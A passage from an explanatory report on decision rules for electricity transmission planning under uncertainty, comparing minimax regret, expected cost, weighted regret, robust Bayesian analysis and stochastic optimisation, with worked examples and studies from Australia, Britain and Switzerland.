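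Decision theorists generally want a rule to satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that a new option should not change the choice unless it becomes the choice. Wald's rule and average cost satisfy this condition because neither measures a plan against its rivals, but minimax regret does not. Comparing plans in pairs by minimax regret can even produce a cycle. If three plans cost (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) in three scenarios, the second beats the first, the third beats the second and the first beats the third.

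A company that wanted to build Large could exploit this by also submitting the fourth plan with a very optimistic cost estimate for high demand, knowing that it would never have to deliver at that price. With the other two costs at 30, any estimate below 14 would make Large win. Anderson and Zachary proved that if a plan is the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can always devise an extra plan that makes it win. Some of these decoys would be hard to pass off as real, however. To make Small win, the decoy would need a negative total cost for building and running the whole power system under low demand.

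A proposal can also harm a competitor without anyone intending it. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, the planner can choose any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z, and minimax regret selects only Y. Without Z on the list, it would have selected both X and Y. Z is not built in either case, but X's developer loses a contract because Z was proposed. The example shows that this can happen in a selection like National Grid's annual one, but it is not evidence that it has happened.

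### Defences and remedies

Some decision theorists defend minimax regret. Jörg Stoye (2011) set out eight axioms that together imply it. One is a weaker form of independence, which requires that a new plan not change the choice if, in every scenario, some existing plan is at least as good. A fourth plan costing 30, 30 and 20 would therefore have no effect in the example, because Large already costs 18 under high demand. This gives planners some protection if they have searched properly for the cheapest plan in each scenario, as AEMO tries to do. Only a plan that costs less in some scenario than the one they found can then change the benchmark, and they can check its cost estimate before adding it to the matrix.

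For a public investment, the availability of a plan costing 10 seems too weak a reason to switch lines, because consumers would still pay the same costs for Medium or Large. The argument for moving the benchmark is that, if the plan really is available, a company that builds Medium and meets high demand has missed a bigger saving than it would have otherwise.

Changing how planners combine regrets cannot remove the problem entirely. Anderson and Zachary proved that, with three or more plans, any continuous rule that combines regrets and satisfies full independence amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Savage himself published axioms in 1954 under which a rational person acts as if they had probabilities in mind.

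Planners can partly fix this by measuring each plan against the median cost in a scenario instead of the lowest, so that a single very cheap outlier has less influence. In the example, the choice is then Medium with or without the fourth plan. But adding a second copy of the fourth plan would shift the medians enough to change the choice to Large, so planners would still have to screen out near-duplicates.

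To address minimax regret's dependence on extreme scenarios, Dent and colleagues suggest dividing the scenarios into two groups. Planners would use a core group of roughly equally plausible scenarios to find several good plans, and a wider group of unlikely ones to test how those plans could fail. Dent and colleagues do not believe any automatic method can find the best decision under deep uncertainty, so they would have people weigh the results.

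Anderson and Zachary keep a formula but limit how much an extreme scenario can count. Anderson tried this on the 2015 capacity decision. He grouped the cases into five families, each with one main scenario and seven variants, after adding the variants that National Grid had left out for three of its main scenarios. Within a family, each variant had to be at least a tenth as likely as the main scenario and no more likely than it. For each family he found the probabilities within those limits that made the expected regret largest, then chose the capacity that made the worst family's figure as small as possible:

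minimise over x: max over families f of [ max over allowed p of Σ pᵢRᵢ(x) ], where i runs over the cases in family f

The result was 47.65 gigawatts, compared with 47.79 for plain minimax regret. At most two families determine the answer, but all eight cases in each contribute to it, so a single cold winter can no longer set one side of the calculation by itself. However, someone has to choose the limits of a tenth and one, which requires the judgements about likelihood that planners had adopted minimax regret to avoid.

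## Putting probabilities on the scenarios

If planners can't avoid judging likelihoods, they can state the judgement as a probability for each scenario and choose the plan that costs least on average. The expected cost of plan i is

ECᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ cᵢⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of scenario j and the probabilities add up to 1. In the invented example of the three transmission lines, giving each level of demand a probability of one third produces these figures, in billions of dollars:

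| | Low demand | Central demand | High demand | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 16 | 30 | 18.7 |
| Medium | 12 | 14 | 21 | 15.7 |
| Large | 17 | 17 | 18 | 17.3 |

The company builds Medium, as it did under minimax regret.

Expected regret always ranks the plans in the same order as expected cost. Here each plan's expected regret is 14 lower than its expected cost, because the lowest costs in the three columns (10, 14 and 18) average 14. The dispute is therefore about whether planners can defend the probabilities they use to calculate either average.

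### Reasons to refuse

A scenario describes one path in detail, and the real world will almost certainly not follow it exactly. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, give the example of an energy scenario with an electricity price for every year. The chance of exactly those prices is close to zero, as is the chance of every other scenario in the set, so the probabilities cannot sensibly add up to 1. Planners can instead define scenarios by broad levels, such as high or low prices, but they still have to pick particular prices for the model. They could also reserve some probability for "something else", but the outcome matrix would then need a cost for every plan in a future nobody has described.

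A published probability can also change what it predicts. If a government reads that it will probably miss its emissions target, it may tighten its policy, which would make the estimate wrong. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest this is one reason the United Nations' climate panel attaches no probabilities to its emissions scenarios.

Another objection to assigning probabilities is political. AEMC's *Treatment of policies and costs in the ISP* (2026) refused the think tank's request partly because people would contest any judgement by AEMO of how likely governments were to meet their targets. An operator that gave a minister's target a 30% chance would be taking sides in politics, and companies with money at stake would attack the figure.

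### The judgement in the list of scenarios

Planners who refuse to state probabilities have already judged likelihood, because they left out some futures as too unlikely. In February 2025, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans Britain's grid, published advice on this from three University of Edinburgh statisticians. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, call the objectivity of minimax regret "illusory", since a scenario can only be inside the set or outside it, which in effect gives the planner only two levels of likelihood. In the invented example, a planner using expected cost could add very high demand with a probability of 5% and still build Medium, whereas minimax regret switched to Large.

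Calling the scenarios equally plausible doesn't avoid the problem. In 2014 Gary Dolphin, a National Grid manager, said the company applied no probabilities, adding, "We like to believe each scenario is equally plausible". Wheatcroft and colleagues note that this amounts to endorsing the view that no scenario is more likely than another. With equal probabilities, an outcome's total probability also depends on how many scenarios include it. If three near-copies replaced the high-demand scenario and all five scenarios had the same probability, high demand would have a 60% probability, and Large would become the cheapest plan on average (17.6, against 17.8 for Medium).

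Dent and colleagues go further and, relying on Savage's 1954 axioms, call using expected cost in principle the only scientifically rational approach. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because a planner can reject an axiom. They also concede that planners are often very unsure of the probabilities and that the people involved may disagree about them. The objections show that nobody can defend a precise probability such as 27%, but planners may not need one, since they only have to rank the plans.

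### How wrong the probabilities can be

In the invented example, write p(low), p(central) and p(high) for the three probabilities. Comparing expected costs shows when Medium stops being the best choice:

- Medium loses to Large only if 3p(high) > 5p(low) + 3p(central).
- Medium loses to Small only if 2p(low) > 2p(central) + 9p(high).

The numbers are the differences between the plans' costs. For instance, Large costs 3 less than Medium if demand is high, but 3 more if demand is central and 5 more if it is low.

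Because the probabilities add up to 1, the conditions simplify. Large wins only if p(high) is above ½ + p(low)/3, and Small wins only if p(low) is above ½ + 7p(high)/4. So for Large to win, the probability of high demand must be above 50% even if low demand is impossible, and above 59% if the probability of low demand is 27%. For Small to win, the probability of low demand must be above 50% even if high demand is impossible, and above 67.5% if the probability of high demand is 10%.

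In robust Bayesian analysis, the planner chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, then varies the probabilities over a plausible range to see whether the choice changes. Suppose one adviser puts high demand at 15% and another at 45%, and they differ by as much on low demand. Medium has the lowest expected cost for every combination in that range, so the planner can choose it without resolving their disagreement.

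Dent and colleagues call a decision robust if it remains optimal or close to optimal as the assumptions vary, including the probabilities, the costs and the list of scenarios. For example, if high demand had a probability of 70% and the other two scenarios 15% each, Medium would cost 18.6 on average and Large 17.7. A company might still choose Medium because it does better under other assumptions.

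The method still requires judgement. If the plausible range for the probability of high demand ran from 20% to 80%, the company would have to decide whether to believe the upper end. But the disagreement is now about one question, whether high demand is much more likely than not, and evidence about factories or data centres can help answer it.

Robust Bayesian analysis is harder to apply when events can branch in many ways over decades, or when planners can't list the main possibilities. Dent and colleagues accept that planners facing deep uncertainty may only be able to put limits on some probabilities, and that some methods for handling it don't use probabilities. But they think NESO's network decisions are too well structured to need such methods. That may be optimistic for a plan that covers the next 25 years.

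### Weighted regret

Some planners want to recognise that scenarios differ in likelihood but keep minimax regret's protection against a bad outcome. Mancarella, Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues (2020), in *Study of advanced modelling for network planning under uncertainty*, proposed a compromise to National Grid:

choose the plan i with the smallest maxⱼ wⱼrᵢⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of scenario j. AEMO uses this rule for its risk-averse ranking. At the time, Mancarella and colleagues found no system operator in their international survey that put probability weights on its scenarios.

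One argument is that minimax regret already contains weights. Multiplying every regret by the same weight doesn't change which plan comes first, so the unweighted rule is equivalent to the weighted one with equal probabilities. The algebra is right, but it holds whatever the common factor represents, so it doesn't show that the weights are probabilities.

Their main argument for the rule is caution. They tested it under high, medium and low demand on a small model network, where the planner could build each of three lines at full size, at half size or not at all. With equal weights, weighted regret selects the third line at half size. Their figures imply that expected cost would select the same line at full size. The half-size line reduces the largest regret from $2,279 to $1,653 for the day they modelled but costs $308 more on average, which a cautious planner might well accept.

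They also mapped which plan was best under each rule as the weights changed. Where the rules agreed, the planner didn't have to choose between them. For example, the half-size second line was best under both rules as long as the weight on high demand was at most 15% and the weight on low demand was at most 35%. This mapping serves much the same purpose as robust Bayesian analysis.

Dent and colleagues object that the weights are not probabilities in any usual sense, because no theory of probability leads from them to this rule. The invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the company gives low, central and high demand weights of 15%, 40% and 45%:

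| | Weighted regret, low | Weighted regret, central | Weighted regret, high | Largest | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0.80 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 21.40 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 16.85 |
| Large | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 17.45 |

The weighted-regret rule selects Large, although Medium costs $0.6 billion less on average. Large has substantial regrets under both low and central demand, but the rule counts only the bigger one.

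Now suppose an analyst splits high demand into two identical scenarios, each with half the original weight (22.5%). Every expected cost stays the same, but Medium's largest weighted regret falls to 0.68, so the company switches to Medium. With real probabilities, splitting a scenario this way shouldn't change the decision.

When the planner is choosing a single quantity, such as how much capacity to buy, changing the weights may not change the choice gradually. According to Dent and colleagues, reducing the weight of the most extreme scenario has no effect until the weight is low enough that the scenario no longer affects the choice and another takes its place. Weighted regret is also vulnerable to decoy plans, as the unweighted rule is.

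A cautious planner can use expected cost by making large costs count more than proportionally. If the company squared every cost before averaging, an outcome twice as expensive would count four times as much. With equal probabilities, the averages would be 419 for Small, 260 for Medium and 301 for Large, so Medium would still be best. Someone has to choose how sharply the penalty rises, but that choice is at least explicit and separate from judging how likely each scenario is.

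### How AEMO set its weights

AEMO has to identify a most likely scenario because AER guidelines require its chosen path to have a positive net benefit in that scenario. For the 2024 plan it used a Delphi panel, a group whose members give estimates, compare them and revise them. AEMO's *2024 ISP Delphi Panel* (2023) reports weights of 43% for the central scenario, Step Change; 42% for the slower Progressive Change; and 15% for Green Energy Exports. Step Change was therefore officially the most likely scenario by one percentage point. Consumer advocates were the largest group on the panel, at 31%, and the weights differed between groups, so a different membership could easily have put Progressive Change first.

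In its *2025-26 Inputs, Assumptions and Scenarios*, AEMO describes how it set the weights for the 2026 plan. In September 2025 it held a full-day workshop with 25 representatives of the energy sector. They discussed the 18 parameters behind the scenarios and voted on them individually and anonymously. AEMO then combined the votes with its own view of how much each parameter mattered. In November, AEMO (2025) announced the resulting weights of 46% for Step Change and 27% for each of the other two scenarios.

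Anonymous voting makes it harder for a senior or loud participant to sway the others. Judging parameters separately is also easier than judging a whole future at once, but it doesn't show how likely their values are to occur together. Participants might think Step Change has the most likely values for economic growth and household batteries, yet doubt that both would occur.

The weights also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for any other future, including one in which governments miss their targets. The figures, which AEMO calls likelihoods, are better understood as a judgement of how likely the three scenarios are relative to one another.

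Wheatcroft and colleagues describe a more careful way to question experts, developed by Roger Cooke. The organisers also ask about past events whose outcomes the experts don't know. They can use the answers to judge whose probabilities to trust and to help correct for bias. This would be useful for a panel like AEMO's 2024 one, where network companies, generators and retailers made up 30% of the members and had a commercial interest in what gets built.

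In the invented example, only large errors in these weights would matter, since the weight on high demand would have to rise from 27% to the 59% threshold before Large overtook Medium. A real plan with 34 closely matched candidates may be more sensitive to such errors. AEMO could publish the equivalent thresholds for its leading paths.

### The study for NESO

NESO inherited the minimax regret rule from National Grid and commissioned an Edinburgh team to study what should replace it in the Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP), its new long-term plan for Britain's electricity, gas and hydrogen networks. For the study's main report, *CSNP*, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) collected 51 requirements from NESO's staff and scored four methods against 16 criteria. Explainability had the largest weight, 19%, and the ability to handle uncertainty had 9%. Robust Bayesian analysis came first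 and minimax regret second. Another of the four was stochastic optimisation, which the team regarded as essentially the same as robust Bayesian analysis for this purpose.

The Edinburgh team reached the same recommendation in a separate review, but this is weak confirmation. All three team members also co-wrote the main report, and Zachary had been publishing criticism of minimax regret since 2016.

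Palmer and colleagues tested the two leading methods on data based on an earlier British network assessment. The data covered five possible reinforcements, A to E, and four scenarios. The planner could build or omit each one of the reinforcements, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The cost of each combination was its construction cost plus the cost of managing power flows that the network could not carry.

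The study gives the usual formula for regret, but its written explanation subtracts the combination's own lowest cost across all the scenarios. In the invented example, that version would give Large a maximum regret of only 1, because its cost barely varies, so Large would rank first even though Medium is cheaper in two of the three scenarios.

Under minimax regret, the best choice was to build all five reinforcements, with a largest regret of £1.5 million. For the robust Bayesian analysis, Palmer and colleagues let the probability of each scenario range from 0 to 1 and recalculated the expected costs for many combinations of probabilities. Building all five was best in 99.4% of them. Another option was better only when one particular scenario had a probability below 10%, and even then building all five cost less than £50,000 more than the best alternative.

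Since both methods gave the same answer, the test did little to show which was better. Palmer and colleagues then raised the cost of building all five in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%. Minimax regret switched to A, B, C and E, leaving out D. Robust Bayesian analysis also favoured leaving out D, but only in 57% of the probability combinations. Building all five was best in the other 43%. (The study's own table gives 42%, with building only A, B and C best in the last 1%.) If planners gave the scenario with the raised cost a probability of at least 40%, leaving out D would be best in 84% of the remaining combinations.

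The 57 to 43 split showed planners that the decision was close, which the minimax answer alone did not. It also sounds like serious doubt about the plan, but either choice would have been fine. In the study's results, expected regret never exceeded about £8 million without D and £10 million with all five. If £10 million is 0.04% of the cost, the total is about £25 billion, and making the wrong choice would raise the expected cost by less than 0.05%.

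The share of probability combinations in which an option is best also depends on which combinations the planner counts, so it is not the probability that the option is right. In the invented example, if every combination of the three probabilities counts equally, Medium is best in 72% of them, Large in 19% and Small in 9%. If the planner rules out any probability above 50%, Medium's share rises to 100%, although the costs are the same. Palmer and colleagues nevertheless label such shares "Confidence" and suggest telling ministers and the public how confident planners are that an option is best. Reporting the probabilities at which the best option changes, and the money lost by choosing wrongly, would be more informative and harder to misread.

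### What NESO adopted

For electricity, NESO adopted neither minimax regret nor robust Bayesian analysis. NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), published in April, uses cost-benefit analysis on a single pathway. The pathway comes from the Strategic Spatial Energy Plan, which sets out where Britain should put its power stations and storage. NESO prepares several versions and the energy secretary chooses one. NESO then proceeds as follows:

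1. It combines possible reinforcements into a range of network designs and keeps those with the highest net present value, meaning discounted benefits minus discounted costs.
2. It ranks these designs on their effects on the environment and communities, and on how easy they would be to build and operate. Designs that rank well on every criterion go on to a shortlist.
3. It carries out a fuller cost-benefit analysis of the shortlist and uses this, along with effects it can't price, to select the preferred design.

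NESO may then test the result against other pathways if the plan's governing committees think it appropriate. Its examples of sensitivities include different construction costs, delivery dates and weather years. Gas projects are tested against all the pathways in NESO's *Future Energy Scenarios* as well as the chosen one.

According to NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP) Methodology appendices* (2026), using the chosen pathway lets NESO build ahead of future connections and keep the network in line with the spatial plan. It also allows the British, Scottish and Welsh governments and the regulator to endorse the result. This makes some sense, because if the government can steer where companies build wind farms, the farms' location becomes partly a decision and less of an uncertainty.

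But the government can't choose how fast demand will grow or what gas will cost, and using a single pathway in effect assigns a probability of 100% to one combination of the two. The outcome matrix then has only one column, so minimax regret and expected cost always lead to the same choice. In the invented example, whether the company built Small, Medium or Large would depend entirely on the level of demand assumed in the minister's pathway.

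NESO could still use robust Bayesian analysis in the sensitivities. It has until 31 December 2027 to agree with Ofgem which sensitivities to run and how to use them, and it expects to publish the first full plan at the end of 2028.

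## Plans that hedge across scenarios

Minimax regret and expected cost can only choose among the plans already listed in the outcome matrix. Optimising each scenario separately tends to leave out flexible plans, because each optimisation assumes perfect foresight and flexibility is worth paying for only when the future is uncertain. There is no reason to pay for a line that the company could easily enlarge if demand is assumed to stay low, and the optimal plan when demand is assumed to soar is to build the large line at once.

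### A plan that is best in no scenario

Suppose the company in the invented example could also build in stages. It puts up a small line now, but on taller towers and a wider strip of land, so that it can quickly add a second circuit if demand grows. With equal probabilities, the four plans compare as follows, in billions of dollars:

| | Low demand | Central demand | High demand | Average cost | Largest regret |
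|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 16 | 30 | 18.67 | 12 |
| Medium | 12 | 14 | 21 | 15.67 | 3 |
| Large | 17 | 17 | 18 | 17.33 | 7 |
| Staged | 11 | 15 | 19 | 15.00 | 1 |

Staged costs 1 more than the cheapest plan in every column. Under low demand the company has paid for towers it doesn't need, and under high demand it has to send crews out twice. Yet Staged has both the lowest average cost and the smallest regret. Because it is never the cheapest, adding it doesn't change the other plans' regrets, so it doesn't act as a decoy.

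Staged remains the best choice even if the probabilities are far off. Medium has a lower expected cost than Staged only if the probability of central demand is above 50% plus half the probability of high demand. Even if low demand is impossible, Large has a lower expected cost than Staged only if the probability of high demand is above 67%.

A search for near-optimal plans could have found the Staged plan, because it costs at most 10% more than the cheapest plan in each scenario. AEMO adds some such plans by hand when it includes early work on a disputed project. But with dozens of possible lines, planners can't expect to think of every useful combination.

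### Deciding now and adapting later

Two-stage stochastic optimisation searches for such combinations by computer. The planner makes the near-term investments now, then learns which scenario has come about, and then makes the remaining decisions to suit it. The problem is to

minimise over x: Σⱼ pⱼ [ min over y of C(x, y, sⱼ) ]

where pⱼ is the probability of scenario j and the part in square brackets is the earlier formula for one cell of the outcome matrix, with x for the near-term investments and y for all later decisions. The difference is that x now covers every possible combination of near-term investments, instead of the few that planners have entered as rows.

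Each scenario has its own copy of y, but all the scenarios share one x, a condition modellers call non-anticipativity. It stops the company from building a large line in the scenarios where demand will rise and a small one in the others, because the company must build before it knows which scenario will occur. Without the condition, the problem would split into a separate optimisation for each scenario, which planners already run.

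If the best plan for each scenario starts with the same investments, those investments are also the best start under uncertainty, as van der Weijde and Hobbs (2011) point out in *Planning electricity transmission to accommodate renewables*. Investments that appear in most of the plans, but not all, are not guaranteed to be part of the best start.

### Two measures of what uncertainty costs

The expected value of perfect information is the average amount the planner would save by knowing the scenario before choosing a plan. In the example, a company that always knew the scenario would pay $10 billion, $14 billion or $18 billion, an average of $14 billion. Staged costs $15 billion on average, so perfect information is worth $1 billion, and no real forecast can be worth more. If Staged were unavailable, the best plan would be Medium and perfect information would be worth $1.67 billion, so a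 flexible plan partly substitutes for a better forecast.

The value of the stochastic solution is the amount the planner saves by optimising over all the scenarios instead of one. A company that planned only for central demand would build Medium at an average cost of 15.67, so the value is 15.67 − 15 = 0.67. The value would be 3.67 if the company planned only for low demand, and 2.33 if it planned only for high demand.

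This second measure can overstate the method's benefit, because it compares the method with a planner who ignores every scenario but one. A planner who fills in the matrix and picks the row with the lowest average cost has already avoided the worst of those mistakes. A fairer measure is how much adding the missing row would reduce that lowest average cost.

### Six scenarios for the British grid

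Van der Weijde and Hobbs divided Britain into seven regions and considered five possible grid reinforcements. The grid company could start each in 2010 or 2020, and each took ten years to complete. Generating companies then decided what to build and where, taking the new lines into account. The study used six equally likely scenarios, which differed in fuel prices, construction costs, demand, carbon prices and renewable energy targets.

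Three of the reinforcements increased capacity between Scotland, where the wind is strongest, and England. They were an upgrade of existing lines (935 megawatts) and two undersea cables, one on each coast (1,530 megawatts each). The table shows what the company would start in 2010 under each approach. It also gives each approach's extra expected cost compared with the best plan, under which the whole system cost £123.6 billion.

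| Started in 2010 | Best plan for | Extra expected cost (£ million) | Largest regret (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low Cost Conventional | 487 | 2,583 |
| Western cable | Status Quo | 111 | 1,344 |
| Upgrade and western cable | Techno+ | 7 | 906 |
| Upgrade and both cables | Low Cost DG, Low Cost Large Scale Green, Paralysis | 4 | 1,238 |
| Both cables | None of the six | 0 | 1,081 |

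The plan with the lowest expected cost was therefore not among the single-scenario plans, which theory predicts can happen. A planner who looked for common elements would have missed it too. The western cable appeared in five of the six plans, the upgrade in four and the eastern cable in three, so the planner would probably have paired the western cable with the upgrade.

Leaving out the best plan would have cost only £4 million, and that margin depends on the probabilities. In the Paralysis scenario, building almost anything on land becomes much more expensive. If its probability were about 18% instead of 16.7%, the upgrade and both cables would be cheapest on the study's figures. The large loss came from building nothing, which was the right choice only in the scenario with cheap gas, cheap conventional power stations and no renewables target.

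Planning for a single scenario cost an average of £103 million across the six possible mistakes. That is under 0.1% of the system's total cost, but about 8% of the cost of the two cables. Perfect information would have been worth £3.7 billion if both the grid company and the generating companies had it, but only £102 million if the grid company alone did. Most of the benefit came from putting the right power stations in the right places.

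Van der Weijde and Hobbs also calculated that fixing the 2020 investments in advance, so that they were the same in every scenario, would add £27 million to the cost. The figure is small because the best plan started nearly everything in 2010, to avoid losing a decade of benefits, and added lines in 2020 only in the Paralysis scenario.

Cautious planners could choose different plans, depending on which outcome they most wanted to avoid. Under minimax regret, the best choice was the upgrade and the western cable, which add less capacity than the two cables, because the company would most regret overbuilding if conventional power turned out cheap. A planner who gave extra weight to high total costs would build all three, because they helped most under Paralysis, the most expensive scenario.

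The model simplified reality by assuming that generating companies compete perfectly and that everyone learns in 2020 exactly which scenario they are in. In practice, a grid company in 2020 would still be uncertain about 2030.

### A tree of Australian scenarios

A scenario tree lets the planner learn gradually. It starts from a single point, splits after a few years and again later. At each branching point, the planner invests based on what has happened so far and the probabilities of what could follow.

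Puschel-Lovengreen, Mhanna and Mancarella, in *Flexible planning of low-carbon power systems under deep uncertainty*, built a scenario tree from the four scenarios in AEMO's 2022 plan. They added paths that cross from one scenario to another, such as a slow transition that speeds up after 2027, bringing the total to 18. The planner could choose among 34 transmission options, each taking five years to complete. The study took power stations and storage from AEMO's plan.

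They compared the stochastic plan with the one that minimax regret selects from the cheapest plans for the 18 paths:

| | Stochastic plan | Minimax regret plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcements started in 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected cost over 20 years (A$ billion) | 22.9 | about 24.4 |
| Cost on its most expensive path (A$ billion) | 25.1 | about 29 |

The stochastic model was bound to have the lower expected cost, because it minimises that quantity on that tree. Its lower worst-case cost is more interesting because the model does not minimise it directly. Two of the three authors had also worked on the 2020 study for National Grid, in which Mancarella and colleagues described minimax regret as "intrinsically 'less risky'" than a probabilistic method. The two findings are compatible, because a plan with small regrets can still be very expensive, and a consumer worried about bills would probably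 care more about cost than regret.

The size of the advantage is doubtful, however, because the minimax regret plan was frozen while the stochastic plan could change at each branch. Puschel-Lovengreen and colleagues acknowledge that AEMO and National Grid do not apply the rule that way. A fairer test would fix only the single reinforcement started in 2022 and let the company adapt afterwards. Some, perhaps most, of the A$1.5 billion difference would then disappear. The researchers say in a project report published by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that they wanted to illustrate the methods and not to compare their results with AEMO's plan.

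### Strategies drawn from a thousand scenarios

Another approach keeps the separate optimisations but runs many more of them. Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, used it to ask how Switzerland should use its limited supply of wood waste, manure and other biomass in 2050. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They drew 1,000 scenarios at random, varying demand, the discount rate, and the cost and availability of technologies and fuels.
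2. They found the cheapest energy system for each one. The amount of biomass turned into liquid fuel ranged from nothing to 24.8 terawatt-hours a year.
3. They sorted the 1,000 results into five strategies with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The first was whether at least 11 terawatt-hours of biomass went into liquid fuels.
4. They imposed each strategy on all 1,000 scenarios, let the model choose everything else at the lowest cost, and calculated the regret.

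A strategy that used biomass for both fuels and chemicals had the lowest average regret, 39 million Swiss francs a year, and the lowest maximum regret, 562 million, but it was the best choice in only 26% of the scenarios. The other four leading strategies had average regrets of 55 million to 186 million. Continuing the present pattern, in which biomass mostly provides heat and electricity, had an average regret of 3.2 billion francs and was never the best choice. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence against continuing the present pattern than for choosing any one of the leading strategies.

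The ranking by average regret still depends on probabilities, because the 1,000 scenarios were drawn from ranges in which all values were assumed to be equally likely and all factors independent of one another. The strategies are also loose limits on biomass use, and Wiest and colleagues note that this lets the model adapt substantially, which makes regret look smaller.

In a follow-up study, *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty*, Wiest, Turan and colleagues (2026) optimised the Swiss energy system over the whole period from 2025 to 2050, not just for 2050, in another 1,000 scenarios. They grouped the resulting systems into six typical states, defined a strategy as a sequence of these states, and compared three strategies. One keeps gas boilers in most homes and removes carbon dioxide to compensate. Another moves early to heat pumps and Alpine solar panels. The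 third, Late switch, follows the gas strategy until 2040 and then changes to heat pumps.

| Regret (billion Swiss francs) | Lowest of the three in | Average | Average of worst 10% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and CO₂ removal | 54% of scenarios | 2.4 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| Early electrification | 39% | 3.2 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Late switch | 7% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 11.6 |

Like Staged, Late switch is a hedging plan. It is seldom the best, but it has the lowest average regret in the worst tenth of scenarios, a common measure of bad outcomes. It is also the least sensitive to technology costs. As these rise across their range, the average regret of early electrification climbs from 1.9 to 5.6 billion francs and that of the gas strategy falls from 4.3 to 1.7 billion, while that of Late switch stays between 2.4 and 3.7 billion. The best choice still depends on the planner's attitude to risk, since each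 of the three strategies is best in one of the last three columns. All the averages are around 0.5% or 0.6% of the total cost of the transition.

The table probably undervalues the first and third strategies, because its regrets are calculated as if Switzerland commits to one of them in advance. The two are the same until 2040, so Switzerland could start on both at once and choose between them with fifteen more years of information. Wiest and colleagues also ran cases that fix only the path to 2035, and found that the best system for 2050 depends on that path.

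Both Swiss studies draw their strategies from plans that were optimal in at least one scenario, so they could still leave out a plan like Staged, which is optimal in none. Stochastic optimisation can find such a plan.

### Computing time, probabilities and explanation

The main practical obstacle is the size of the model, because every scenario needs its own copy of the later decisions. The Australian model had over 21 million variables, and solving it once took 21.5 hours on 30 processors, even though it represented each year by six weeks and left out the choice of power stations. The British model used 500 sampled hours of the year, and a third round of investment would have made it several times larger. Planners can use fewer scenarios to make room for more detail, but then the result depends on which ones they keep.

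The method also requires a probability for every scenario, and for every branch if the scenarios form a tree. The Australian team set the branch probabilities by a rule of thumb and described them as illustrative. Planners can rerun the model with different probabilities, as in robust Bayesian analysis, but each run takes 21.5 hours, so they can't try many.

The answer is also harder to defend in public. An operator can explain a plan for Step Change by describing that scenario, but Staged matches no scenario, and under each one a critic can point to a cheaper plan. Wiest and colleagues add that a model that returns a single best answer may put decision-makers off, because people dislike having only one option. They also say it does little to help decision-makers explore the trade-offs. A planner could meet both objections by using the stochastic model to find candidate plans and then entering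 them in an ordinary outcome matrix, which shows everyone what each plan costs in each scenario.

### Options and triggers

Real options analysis applies the same reasoning to a single project. The name comes from finance, where an option is a right, but not an obligation, to buy something later. Unlike Small, Staged includes an option to expand. The option costs an extra 1 if demand is low and saves 11 if demand is high, so it is worth having even if high demand has only about a 9% chance and demand is otherwise low.

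The analysis changes the decision when the company can wait and would learn something useful by waiting. A transmission line whose expected benefits slightly exceed its costs would pass an ordinary appraisal, but the company may do better to delay it if two more years would show whether anyone will use it. According to van der Weijde and Hobbs, California's grid operator chose an option between building and waiting around 2010. It paid for planning and design studies of lines to several possible wind, solar and geothermal areas so that it could build quickly once it was clear where developers were going.

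In an adaptive pathway, planners also write down in advance what would trigger the next investment. The company might commit to adding the second circuit once peak demand in the cities passes a certain level. This matters because Staged costs 19 under high demand only if the company notices the growth and acts in time. If hesitation or a slow permit raised that cost above 21, Medium would again be the cheaper plan on average.

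## When events fall outside the scenario set

Minimax regret, expected cost and stochastic optimisation all take the list of scenarios as given, so a planner who uses them learns nothing about futures outside that list. Researchers have compared several decades of energy scenarios with what later happened. Ranges for total energy use have held up fairly well, at least when researchers pool the work of several organisations. Ranges for electricity demand, fuel prices and new technologies have held up less well.

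### Scoring a range

The simplest score is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall between the lowest and highest scenarios. Coverage means little unless the width of the range is also known, because scenarios ranging from a halving to a tripling of demand would cover almost any outcome but would not help planners choose a power station.

Small sets should miss fairly often. Suppose an unbiased planner draws n demand figures at random from the same range of possibilities as the real outcome. With the outcome, that makes n + 1 figures, each equally likely to be the highest or the lowest, so

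chance that the outcome falls outside the range = 2/(n + 1)

If the scenarios and the actual outcome were independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, the chance of the outcome falling outside the scenarios' range would be 50% for three scenarios, 40% for four and 0.2% for a thousand. Planners usually choose low and high cases deliberately, so their ranges should miss less often than this. A single miss by a set of four scenarios is weak evidence of bias, but repeated misses on the same side suggest it.

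Other researchers score the model instead of the range by starting it in a past year, running it to the present and comparing the results with history, which modellers call hindcasting. Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2022), in *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models*, did this with an electricity model of 31 European countries from 1990 to 2019 and compared 24 ways of scoring it. They recommend using five together, three of which are "symmetric" errors. An ordinary percentage error is larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate by the same factor. For example, a projection of 100 is 75% too low if the outcome is 400, but a projection of 400 is 300% too high if the outcome is 100. Dividing the gap by the average of the two figures gives 120% in both cases. These scores measure how far one projection was from the outcome, not whether a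 set of scenarios covered it.

### Britain, 1978 to 2002

In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues reviewed twelve British scenario exercises published between 1978 and 2002. Seven gave enough detail to compare with the country's actual primary energy demand, which is all the energy it used, including what power stations lost as heat. Together, these seven covered the actual trend.

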